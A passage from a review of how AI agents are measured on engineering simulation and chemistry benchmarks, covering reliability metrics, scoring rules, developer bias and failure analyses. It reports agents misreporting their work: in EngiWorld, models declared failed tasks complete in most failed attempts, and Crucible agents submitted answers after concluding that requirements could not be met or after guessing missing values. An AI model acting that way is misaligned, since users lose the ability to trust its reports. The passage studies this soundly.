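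An agent can also fix an error several steps later, which the simple formula leaves out. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this could help with a model that uses invented probabilities. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, it has about a 5% chance of finishing 100 steps with a clean run. If it has a 25% chance at each step of finding and fixing the error, that chance rises to about 60%.

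Splitting a task into very small steps makes errors easier to catch. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach on a task so long that, under the product rule, almost any agent would fail. To have even a 50% chance of completing a million steps, an agent must average no more than about one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps. Simulations are harder to split this way because their settings depend on one another.

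Finally, some errors don't affect the result. If only half of the uncorrected errors do, the success rate is the same as if there were half as many. In Kraishan's experiment, runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs agreed 63.3% of the time. However, the comparison covered the state of files, bookings and accounts, but not what the agent told the user. It would therefore miss a wrong number in the agent's report, and that number is usually the purpose of a simulation.

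### Success once and success every time

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so researchers often run each task several times. They use two measures with confusingly similar names:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is useful to a chemist who can easily test every answer and keep the best one, while an engineer who needs the same ParaView image after every design change is better served by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

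Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure the consistency of customer-service agents; pass@k was already common in tests of programming. If a task has c successes in n runs, they estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, for example, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

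The average success rate, pass^1, can hide very different behaviour. Compare an agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest with an agent that succeeds half the time on every task:

| | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Users can learn which tasks to give the agent in the top row. They would have to check every result from the other one.

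Real agents fall in between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail requests on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts only about 25% of the time (pass^8). If every request had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). *CORE-Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern when agents had to reproduce the results of published papers. On its hardest level, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 22.2% of the time on a single attempt and 8.9% of the time on all three attempts (pass^3). Both results are from 2024 and are a weak guide to how current models perform.

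### Measuring reliability in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve measures that cover more than repeated success, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times.

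The researchers measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions, such as a reworded request or a tool fault, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1. To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is and compare its answer with the outcome. Safety covers how often agents break rules and how serious the consequences are.

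Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. Most handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On the general assistant tasks, however, models did not get noticeably better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An engineer would need that difference in confidence to decide which simulations to check by hand.

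An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so readers need to consider that score alongside accuracy. The good results for tool faults are also weak evidence of how agents handle silent errors, because most of the injected faults were visible failures such as timeouts and error responses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability as a dimension of reliability for agents that act on external systems.

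### The unknown values of p, d and r

The formulas show how errors combine, but they don't give the real values of p, d and r for an agent that runs OpenFOAM or a quantum-chemistry program. Those values can't be worked out from final success rates either, because very different agents can have the same rate. An agent with p = 0.90, d = 0.2 and r = 0.8 completes 42% of ten-step tasks, and so does one that gets only 60% of steps right at first but catches and repairs 79% of its errors. Adding a check would help the first agent much more, since it misses most of its errors.

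Researchers can learn more by inserting a known error and tracking what happens. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a tool a wrong input in a valid format and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. Even then, d is not a fixed property of the agent because, as *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may reveal the error in time, too late, or never. An agent that never recomputes the drag coefficient from the raw forces may have no chance to notice that the area was wrong.

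## Benchmarks of complete engineering simulations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. In a benchmark of complete simulations, an agent receives a written request, works through every stage, and is scored on the finished result. The score reflects the combined effect of the agent's errors and repairs. Unlike in a demonstration, every agent faces the same tasks and every failure counts.

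### FoamBench

Somasekharan and colleagues built CFDLLMBench in three parts. The most practical is FoamBench, a set of 126 OpenFOAM cases. The other two are CFDCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 90 multiple-choice questions on fluid dynamics.

FoamBench has a basic and an advanced level. For the basic level, the researchers took 11 OpenFOAM tutorials and made ten variants of each by changing values such as the inlet speed, viscosity or wall temperature. The tutorials include a cavity with a sliding wall, flow past a cylinder, and a collapsing column of water that hits an obstacle. Requests at this level are short. For example, a request to simulate supersonic flow over a step gives the solver, inlet conditions, time step and end time, but not the channel's dimensions, because the agent can find those in the tutorial.

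Experts wrote the 16 advanced cases by hand so that no tutorial matches them. Each needs a different turbulence model, a changed domain or a new obstacle. In one case, water or air flows past a diamond-shaped obstacle. The request specifies the channel size, the diamond's position, the turbulence model and a limit of 10,000 cells, and the agent has to create the geometry and mesh from this description. Requests at both levels specify the solver, so the agent does not have to choose one.

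Somasekharan and colleagues score each case in four ways. Two scores measure how closely the agent's folders and the text of its files resemble those of a reference case. The third records whether the simulation ran. The fourth compares the computed values with the reference solution at the final time:

error = 100% × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the agent's value. An error of up to 10% earns 1 point, an error between 10% and 30% earns half a point, and anything larger earns nothing. A case is a success if it ran and earned the full point for accuracy. The similarity of the files does not count towards success.

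Because the formula squares the differences, the 10% threshold allows a typical error of about 32% (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). If an agent's velocities were all 30% too high, for example, the squared error would be 9% and the case would pass. Somasekharan and colleagues defend the threshold with a rule of thumb that wrongly treats this squared error and an ordinary relative error as interchangeable. The loose threshold had a limited effect on their results. Tightening it to 1%, a typical error of 10%, would have reduced the best agent's successes at the basic level from 37 to 29.

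The first results are now mainly of historical interest, since the best of the six language models tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

| Agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Basic: completed | Basic: succeeded | Advanced: completed | Advanced: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent | 83.6% | 33.6% | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| MetaOpenFOAM | 55.5% | 13.6% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Foam-Agent completed 92 of the 110 basic cases. The published averages imply that 37 of these had an error of at most 10%, 20 had an error between 10% and 30% and earned half a point, and 35 were off by more than 30%. So more than a third of the simulations that ran were badly wrong, even by a lenient standard. Foam-Agent succeeded in four of the 16 advanced cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 52%.

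The similarity scores were a poor guide to success. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the basic cases without agent software, its folders resembled the reference more closely than those of Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.91 against 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), but none of its cases ran. Knowledge of the subject was not enough either. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 92% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but Foam-Agent with o3-mini succeeded on only 26% of the basic cases.

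Somasekharan and colleagues believe that an engineer who knows OpenFOAM would easily solve most of the basic cases. That is plausible for variants of tutorials, but they did not test any engineers.

### ExtFoamBench

FoamBench checks the computed values at a single moment, but not whether the solution had converged or whether a drag coefficient was right. Yin and colleagues later built ExtFoamBench, which checks both and uses harder cases.

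ExtFoamBench has 100 tasks in ten families:

- air around an aerofoil
- air around a car
- a supersonic jet entering a cross-flow
- gas flow through a nozzle
- colliding regions of gas at different pressures
- a rising bubble
- a collapsing bubble
- a stirred reactor
- a rotating pump
- turbulent flow close to a wall

Each family has one starting case and nine variants, which change the operating conditions, the shape or mesh, the physical models, the solver settings or the procedure. Some tasks require several simulations. In one, the agent must simulate the colliding gases at three resolutions, extract a profile from each, and align the profiles for comparison. Agents receive complicated shapes, such as the car body, as files.

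Every task has mandatory checks for completion, numerical soundness and the quantity of interest, and a result counts towards the acceptance rate only if it passes them all. For completion, the meshing, the solver and any other required programs must finish within the time limit. For soundness, the mesh must pass OpenFOAM's quality check, temperatures and densities must not be negative, and the residuals must be small. The checks on the quantity of interest depend on the task. An aerofoil's drag coefficient must be within 5% or 0.0005 of the reference, whichever is larger, and the average flow speed in the stirred reactor must be within 10%. Yin and colleagues ran the reference cases themselves and hid the results from the agents.

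EasyFoam's developers tested four systems, including their own agent, on ExtFoamBench and applied similar checks to FoamBench. Another of the systems, ChatCFD, is also an OpenFOAM agent and has its own procedure for generating and repairing cases. All four used the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Tasks | Agent | Completed | Numerically sound | Right quantity of interest | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
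| FoamBench (126) | MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 23.0% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| | Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 36.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| | ChatCFD | 34.9% | 32.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| | EasyFoam | 97.6% | 74.6% | 43.7% | 41.3% |
| ExtFoamBench (100) | MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Foam-Agent | 27% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| | ChatCFD | 13% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| | EasyFoam | 72% | 62% | 7% | 6% |

Ranking the systems by completion rate would have put them in the wrong order. Foam-Agent completed 75 FoamBench tasks and ChatCFD completed 44, but only five of Foam-Agent's results were accepted, compared with 21 of ChatCFD's.

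On ExtFoamBench, EasyFoam failed most often at the last check, on the quantity of interest. It produced 62 numerically sound solutions, and 56 of them failed this check. In 51 of those 56, the agent had extracted the required numbers, but at least one, such as a flow rate or the shape of a bubble, disagreed with the reference. Getting the software to run and converge was therefore no longer the main obstacle for this agent.

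Yin and colleagues also tested whether their tolerances were too strict by doubling those for soundness and for the quantity of interest and rescoring the same results. EasyFoam's accepted results rose from 52 to 62 on FoamBench and from 6 to 9 on ExtFoamBench. The other three each gained two or three on FoamBench and still had none on ExtFoamBench. Most rejected results were therefore far outside the original tolerances.

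A score of zero out of 100 would be compatible with a success rate of up to 3% if the tasks were independent. The true limit is higher because the ten tasks in a family resemble one another.

### Three completion rates for Foam-Agent

Foam-Agent has three published completion rates, from 59.5% to 88.2%.

| Test | Tasks | Base model | Testers | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 110 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Foam-Agent's developers | 88.2% |
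| Somasekharan and colleagues | 110 (FoamBench, basic) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A team including Foam-Agent's developers | 83.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 126 (FoamBench, both levels) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | EasyFoam's developers | 59.5% |

The two higher figures differ by only five cases out of 110. The two papers appear to use the same tasks, since both describe 110 cases in 11 groups and give the same completion rates for MetaOpenFOAM (55.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17.3% with GPT-4o) and for Foam-Agent with GPT-4o (59.1%). A different version of Foam-Agent or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference.

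The drop to 59.5% is harder to explain. The 16 advanced cases that Yin and colleagues included explain little of it. In the results of Somasekharan and colleagues, Foam-Agent completed 102 of the 126 basic and advanced cases, or 81%. Even if it had failed all 16 advanced cases in the later test, it would have completed only 68% of the basic ones.

The base model can make a difference of this size. In the test by Yue and colleagues, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o reduced Foam-Agent's completion rate by 29 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much newer than either model, and EasyFoam completed nearly every FoamBench task with it, so the cause is unlikely to be a general lack of ability. But a scaffold's prompts may suit some models better than others.

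The software also changed, from OpenFOAM 10 in the tests by Somasekharan and colleagues to OpenFOAM 13 in those by Yin and colleagues. The way to start a solver and the format of some files differ between versions, so Yin and colleagues had to adapt the three rival agents and their libraries of examples. Any flaw in these adaptations would lower the rivals' scores. A systematic problem is conceivable, because 70 of the FoamBench results that Foam-Agent completed failed the checks, and 67 of those were still outside the limits after the tolerances were doubled. The same agent had earlier matched a reference on about a third of these tasks, although by a more lenient standard. Nobody has run the old and new versions side by side with the same model, so it is unknown how much each of these causes contributed.

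The time limits were probably not decisive. Foam-Agent had two hours per task, the same as EasyFoam, and up to 25 rounds of review, compared with ten in the test by Yue and colleagues. However, it averaged 58 minutes per basic task, four times as long as EasyFoam, and each of its simulations had to finish within an hour, so a few slow cases may have run out of time.

### Developers who write the test

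Yin and colleagues built both ExtFoamBench and EasyFoam, the agent that scored highest on it. FoamBench's authors likewise include the developers of Foam-Agent. Even in good faith, such teams tend to get results that favour their own agent, because they know it best and test the abilities they have worked on. EasyFoam, for example, checks its own work for completion, soundness and the quantity of interest, which are the three things ExtFoamBench scores.

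Other teams have measured much lower success rates for these agents than their developers reported. MetaOpenFOAM passed 85% of runs in its developers' test of eight tasks, but its second version completed only 28.6% of FoamBench when Yin and colleagues tested it. ChatCFD's developers reported that it completed 82.1% of their cases, with a physical fidelity of 68.1%. In the later test, it completed 34.9% of cases and had 16.7% accepted. Different tasks and scoring rules explain some of the gap. No independent team has published a test of EasyFoam, so its 97.6% should be compared with the 88.2% and 82.1% that the other developers reported for their own systems.

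As precautions, Yin and colleagues fixed the criteria before the evaluation, gave every system the same base model, scored all results with the same program, and hid the reference values from EasyFoam too. Their data also suggest that EasyFoam's lead is not due only to its tailoring to the test. On half of the FoamBench tasks, a general coding agent with the same base model but none of EasyFoam's guidance had 36.5% of its results accepted, a far higher share than any of the three rival CFD agents achieved on the full set.

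The low scores on ExtFoamBench are more trustworthy than the ranking. Developers have an incentive to show their own agent at its best, but Yin and colleagues report that 94 of their agent's 100 results failed.

### Engineering software beyond OpenFOAM

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover other engineering programs and test more recent general-purpose models.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks that use 26 professional programs. The tasks cover mechanical drawing, simulation, manufacturing, building design, electronics and 3D graphics. In 691 tasks the agent works with typed commands and scripts, and in the other 610 it looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. A checking program reopens the agent's files and checks, for example, whether a part has the right dimensions or a simulated value falls within a tolerance. Most tasks are scored pass or fail, but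 in design optimisation, a design that meets all the constraints earns between 0 and 1 depending on its quality. The overall score is the average over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

To limit costs, the team ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 38.6. Qwen3.8 Max, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored between 24 and 27, and Qwen3.8 Flash scored 16.7. All seven scored zero on 129 of the tasks. The scores of the two best models varied widely with the type of task:

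| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choose a suitable program | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Build a model from a drawing | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Optimise a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Pass work through several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solve a problem by any means | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Tasks that pass work through several programs most closely resemble a full simulation project. The seven models succeeded in only six of 168 attempts at these tasks (3.6%). To find out why, Gao and colleagues rewrote some of them so that the agent could reach the same final design with any software and in any order. On the four tasks tested in both forms, all 28 attempts at the original form failed, while 13 of 28 attempts at the rewritten form succeeded. The models could often produce the design but not carry it through the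 required sequence of programs. In one failed attempt, a drawing lost its scale when the next program imported it. Four tasks are too few to show how general this is, and the rewritten form is also easier to pass because it omits the checks on intermediate files.

Many agents did not detect their own failures. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%.

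Most models scored far higher in EngiWorld with typed commands than with mouse and keyboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with commands, almost as much as Claude Opus 5, but only 2.0 with mouse and keyboard. Poor results in EngiWorld can therefore come from trouble with buttons and menus as well as from weak engineering. The OpenFOAM benchmarks avoid this problem because agents write text files instead.

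*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Simulink, a widely used program in which engineers model machines or control systems by connecting blocks in a diagram. Its 101 tasks come from ten fields, including robotics, batteries, aircraft and medical systems. In one task, the agent must model an electric car axle that recovers energy during braking. The agent is told not to store a ready-made speed curve and play it back. The benchmark then runs the model under five conditions the agent has not seen, such as gentler acceleration and weaker braking.

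A model must first pass three gates. The agent has to deliver a file, the file has to run, and the model has to contain the required parts and connections. Models that pass receive up to six marks between 0 and 100, for accuracy, quality of the output, physical mechanism, control, robustness and response over time. The score for a task is their weighted geometric mean,

score = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … ,

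where each v is a mark and the weights w add up to 1. With this formula a single mark of zero makes the whole score zero, so strong results on one aspect cannot hide a complete failure on another.

The team ran each of six combinations of a model and a coding agent three times on every task. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's.

| Agent | Delivered | Ran | Passed all gates | Average score |
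|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Code | 89.8% | 80.9% | 53.8% | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with Claude Code | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Code | 30.4% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 1.6 |

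The reference models averaged 96.0, so high scores are possible. To check the scoring against human judgement, Zhang and colleagues had two experts rate 30 of the agents' models without seeing the scores. The ranking by score agreed closely with the ranking by average expert rating (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the scores are averages of marks, so 42.9 does not mean that 43% of the models were good enough to use.

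The third benchmark gave much higher results. In *Beyond Executable Models*, Wang (2026) collected 232 tasks in Modelica, a language in which engineers write the equations that describe a physical system and the software works out how to solve them. Each task is to repair, create or tune a model. Wang derived the tasks from public models but avoided using those models unchanged, because a language model may have memorised them. A program outside the agent's control scores its submissions.

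| Base model | Pufibara | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 202 (87%) | 185 (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 202 (87%) | 187 (81%) |

Pufibara keeps a list of the engineering requirements and links each simulation result to the version of the model that produced it, so that an old result cannot count as evidence for a revised model. Wang built both the benchmark and Pufibara, the winning agent, so its results call for the same caution as with EasyFoam. This concern applies less to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which passed about 80% of the simulation tasks.

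Several differences could explain why this is so much higher than the scores on ExtFoamBench. Repairing or tuning a model is usually easier than building one, since much of the work is already done. Modelica models also usually describe whole components with a few equations and need no mesh. The choice of tasks and the strictness of the checks probably matter at least as much, because agents scored poorly on Simulink models, which don't need a mesh either. AI agents therefore have no single success rate on engineering simulations.

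### When several set-ups are valid

Two competent engineers can simulate the same flow with different meshes and numerical settings and get slightly different answers. A benchmark that compares every result with one reference may therefore reject good work.

FoamBench is open to this objection for flows that change over time. Behind a cylinder, eddies break away from alternate sides at regular intervals. Two good simulations can agree on the size and frequency of the eddies but differ slightly in when the first one breaks away. If a quantity swings back and forth around zero as a sine wave and the agent's version is shifted by an angle φ, the FoamBench formula gives

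error = 100% × 2(1 − cos φ),

which exceeds 10% once the shift is more than about 18 degrees, or 5% of one cycle. The steady part of the flow dilutes this effect in practice, but a comparison at a single moment can still penalise a difference that no engineer would care about.

Comparing a quantity of interest avoids much of this problem. The drag on an aerofoil in a given wind has one physical value, and results from any two adequate meshes should be close to it. The requests also specify many of the choices, such as the solver or the turbulence model, so fewer legitimate differences are possible. These are good reasons to use a reference for most of ExtFoamBench.

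This kind of check works less well for a quantity that depends on the mesh itself. One family of tasks checks y⁺, which measures how far the centre of the first cell is from the wall compared with the thickness of the slow layer of fluid there. Halving the height of the first cell roughly halves y⁺, and the simulation may be just as good or better. The tolerance is 10% in most cases, so an agent can fail with a sound simulation unless the request specifies the mesh near the wall. Doubling the tolerance would not help, because the difference can be far larger than 20%. Yin and colleagues list y⁺ among the quantities on which EasyFoam's numerically sound results failed, so some of the 51 mismatches may not be real errors.

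Yin and colleagues tested their checks on one task from each family. They repeated the reference run, reran it with a stricter solver tolerance, and ran it with a deliberate physical mistake, such as reversed gravity or a jet at half speed. The checks accepted all the correct runs and rejected all ten wrong ones. But every correct run used the reference set-up, so the test does not show whether the checks would accept another expert's mesh. The mistakes were also large enough that most checks would catch them. A better test would have several experts set up each case independently and base the checks' tolerance on how much their answers differ.

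Gao and colleagues went further by not comparing designs with a single reference and by testing their checking programs on alternative valid solutions as well as deliberately flawed ones. SimuVerity also lets the agent choose the structure of its model and scores only how the model behaves and whether the required mechanisms work. Experts sorted 95 models built by Claude Opus 4.8 according to how closely their structure resembled the reference. The 39 closest had the highest average score, 52, compared with 42 for the 13 most different. Yet seven of the 39 scored zero and two of the 13 scored above 80, so scoring models on resemblance would have misjudged these nine.

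Strict reference matching may make the acceptance rates on ExtFoamBench somewhat too low, but SimuVerity provides evidence that it is not the main reason so many completed simulations fail. Its scoring accepts any structure that meets the requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 still averaged only 43 points, although 86% of its models ran.

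## Benchmarks of complete chemistry tasks

The engineering benchmarks mostly score simulations and designs. Chemists also need molecules, synthesis routes, laboratory procedures and interpretations of measurements, each of which must be checked differently. Crucible Bench (Liu et al., November 2026) covers all four. Its 1,078 tasks fall into 12 families that follow the usual research cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing molecules.

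### How Crucible Bench works

Liu and colleagues took the tasks from 18 published datasets. For each task, the agent receives a goal in ordinary language, any input files, and the tools for that stage of the work. The 75 specialised tools include quantum-chemistry programs, a synthesis planner and software that identifies crystals from X-ray data. Agents can test their laboratory protocols in a robot simulator, but they run no physical experiments. When an agent chooses reaction conditions to try, it receives the yield that chemists previously measured under those conditions.

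A grading program then checks the submitted product, not the wording of the agent's report. Fluent text therefore earns no credit, unlike with the GPT-4 grader that misjudged ChemCrow's answers. The grading rules differ between families.

**Energies.** The agent calculates the energy difference between molecules, or between two shapes of one molecule. It gets 1 point if its answer is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the reference and 0 otherwise. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of two substances at equilibrium by a factor of about five. Agents have 5, 10 or 30 minutes of computing time, so they cannot just run the most accurate method. In one task, the model GLM-5.3 ran a fast method with a large basis set and an accurate method with a small one, then combined the results. It submitted −4.8 against a reference of −5.44 and passed.

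**Synthesis routes.** The agent receives a target molecule and a list of 13,432 purchasable starting materials, and may submit up to ten routes. It gets the point only if one of them is identical to the route in the patent that first described the synthesis.

**Optimisation.** The agent searches for the reaction conditions with the highest yield and has a limited number of experiments. Its score is

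score = (y − r) / (m − r),

where y is the best yield it found, m is the best yield available, and r is the best yield that the same number of randomly chosen experiments would find on average. Negative scores count as 0.

An agent can find one of the best combinations and still score 0 if random search would do better on average. In one task, GLM-5.3-Flash had 20 experiments to search 264 combinations of ligand, base and additive. It found a yield of 49.2%, the 11th best of the 264, but scored 0 because random search would average 52.5%. The agent abandoned the base P2Et after one poor yield, although all four of the best combinations use it.

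### The scores

Of the 14 models that Liu and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score, 0.545 out of 1, and the lowest score was 0.302. The overall score is an average over all tasks, so task families with more tasks affect it more.

| Stage | Family | Tasks | GLM-5.3 | Best of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design a molecule to a specification | 163 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
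| Make | Plan a synthesis route | 100 | 0.200 | 0.310 |
| Make | Choose reaction conditions | 150 | 0.427 | 0.453 |
| Make | Predict a yield | 50 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Make | Turn a written procedure into a protocol | 100 | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| Make | Optimise conditions by experiment | 50 | 0.333 | 0.464 |
| Test | Calculate energies | 70 | 0.629 | 0.814 |
| Test | Calculate solubility-related energies and acidities | 70 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
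| Test | Calculate reaction barriers | 35 | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| Test | Carry out molecular-dynamics workflows | 20 | 0.590 | 0.648 |
| Analyse | Identify a molecule from its spectra | 150 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Analyse | Interpret instrument data | 120 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

On average, the models did best at turning procedures into protocols. Synthesis planning, which here includes choosing conditions and predicting yields, was one of every model's two weakest areas, and most models were also weak at optimisation.

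These differences come partly from the scoring. Protocols get partial credit for each correct ingredient, amount and step, so a score of 0.70 does not mean 70% of the protocols were usable. One protocol scored 0.54 even though the agent had entered the wrong chemical's structure for a main ingredient. An optimisation score of 0.46, by contrast, means the agent achieved almost half of the possible improvement over random search, which a chemist might find useful.

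The poor results on yields are harder to excuse, because the models' reasoning about individual reactions gave them no advantage over a constant answer. Answering 83% every time would score 0.26, as much as the best model and more than the other 13. This comparison slightly favors the constant answer, since nobody could know in advance that 83% would score best.

Success in one area also did not reliably predict success in another. Ling-3.0-Flash came twelfth overall but first in optimisation. One reason is that the three best models overall tended to start the Suzuki coupling tasks with the specialised ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, a simpler ligand that had the highest average yield in most of those tasks. In energy calculations, the mid-ranked Gemma-4-31B scored 0.814, compared with 0.629 for GLM-5.3.

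All 14 models are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, so 0.545 does not show the best that agents could do in late 2026. Other benchmarks give only a rough idea of the gap. On the full set of tasks in SMDD-Bench, which supplied 91 of Crucible's 163 design tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 40.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 39.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 103 of Crucible's design tasks, so it passed at least 31 of the 91 from SMDD-Bench, or 34%. The closed models therefore have no obvious lead on these tasks, although both are now several versions old and Crucible kept only design tasks with a known answer. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a set of 94 tasks from computational materials science, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 90% of single tasks when it had full guidance. It might well score far above 0.545 on Crucible's calculations, but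 nobody has published a test of such a model on them.

### How the answers went wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted 9,587 failed answers by type of error, counting every answer below full marks as a failure. That count is consistent with one answer per model per task, a total of 15,092, which would mean about 64% of answers failed. Only 73 of the 1,078 tasks had no failed answers.

The typical error changed with the stage of research:

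- In design, the molecule most often failed to bind to the target protein as required.
- In making, the proposed reaction conditions differed from the recorded ones.
- In analysis, agents found the right molecular formula but arranged the atoms wrongly.
- In testing, about 78% of failures were numbers outside the tolerance.

For most models, more than half of those wrong numbers were within twice the tolerance. These errors were milder than those in ExtFoamBench, where doubling the tolerances made few failed results pass. But finished calculations could still be badly wrong. For example, one agent reported a reaction barrier of −14 kilocalories per mole.

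In one run, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction with an unusual additive. The model considered whether the additive might poison the catalyst, dismissed the idea as "speculative", and predicted 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. All the models overestimated yields on average, and for reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured value. A likely cause is that chemists mostly publish reactions that work, so language models' training data contains few that fail.

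DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to compare two shapes of a molecule, but the tool rejected four because they would exceed the time limit. The agent recognised that the other four were not enough, yet it estimated the missing part by scaling a correction from the other shape. It submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value. Poor planning caused a similar failure in MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which started with two long calculations and ran out of time before either finished. It then guessed +7.0 from general chemical reasoning, when the reference was −4.8. Agents that ran and timed a short calculation first at least had a result to use if longer ones did not finish.

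In the third case, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next failed to act on a clear warning. It was identifying an unknown compound with a given molecular formula. A tool reported that its leading candidate had a different formula, which ruled that candidate out. The agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second.

Agents also rarely reported that a task was impossible. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet all the requirements, and the correct response was to submit nothing. The 14 models proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that one of the requirements "cannot be satisfied". In those cases, a higher chance of detection in the probability model would not have helped, because the agent had already noticed the problem but did not change its answer.

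Agents also lost points through clerical errors. GLM-5.3 once found ten valid synthesis routes and checked each with the grader's own validation tool. It then retyped the long file, misplaced a bracket, and scored 0 because the grading program could not read it. MiMo-V2.6-Flash chose the right catalyst for another reaction but wrote the structure of a closely related compound, with a nitrogen atom in the wrong position on the ring. Its check confirmed only that the text described a valid molecule. A scaffold could prevent the first error by submitting the file directly, and the second by looking up the catalyst's name in a database, as ChemCrow did. Despite such errors, every model scored far higher with the tools than without them.

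### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move by calculating the forces on them over many tiny time steps. Its benchmarks include *MDGYM* (2026), MDArena and ElectrolyteMD-Bench.

MDArena has 50 tasks from real research projects on biological molecules, mostly in preparing systems and analysing results. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises MDArena's main finding as that agents can carry out the individual operations and still fail the task because they leave out an essential step or check too little. Liu and colleagues used 20 of the tasks in Crucible. They could use only tasks whose reference solution earned full marks on their own system, and just 33 of the 50 met that condition. That may reflect differences in software more than faults in MDArena, but it shows that automatic scoring of simulations can be fragile.

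In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to convert the files for an insulin molecule with attached sugars from one simulation program's format to another's. Two conversion tools rejected the files because the sugars and the protein follow different rules for some of the forces between atoms. The agent traced the problem to the sugars and found a third tool that could handle both sets of rules. When a test simulation ran out of memory, the agent found that the new tool had made the simulation box ten times too wide in each direction. It corrected the size and earned full marks.

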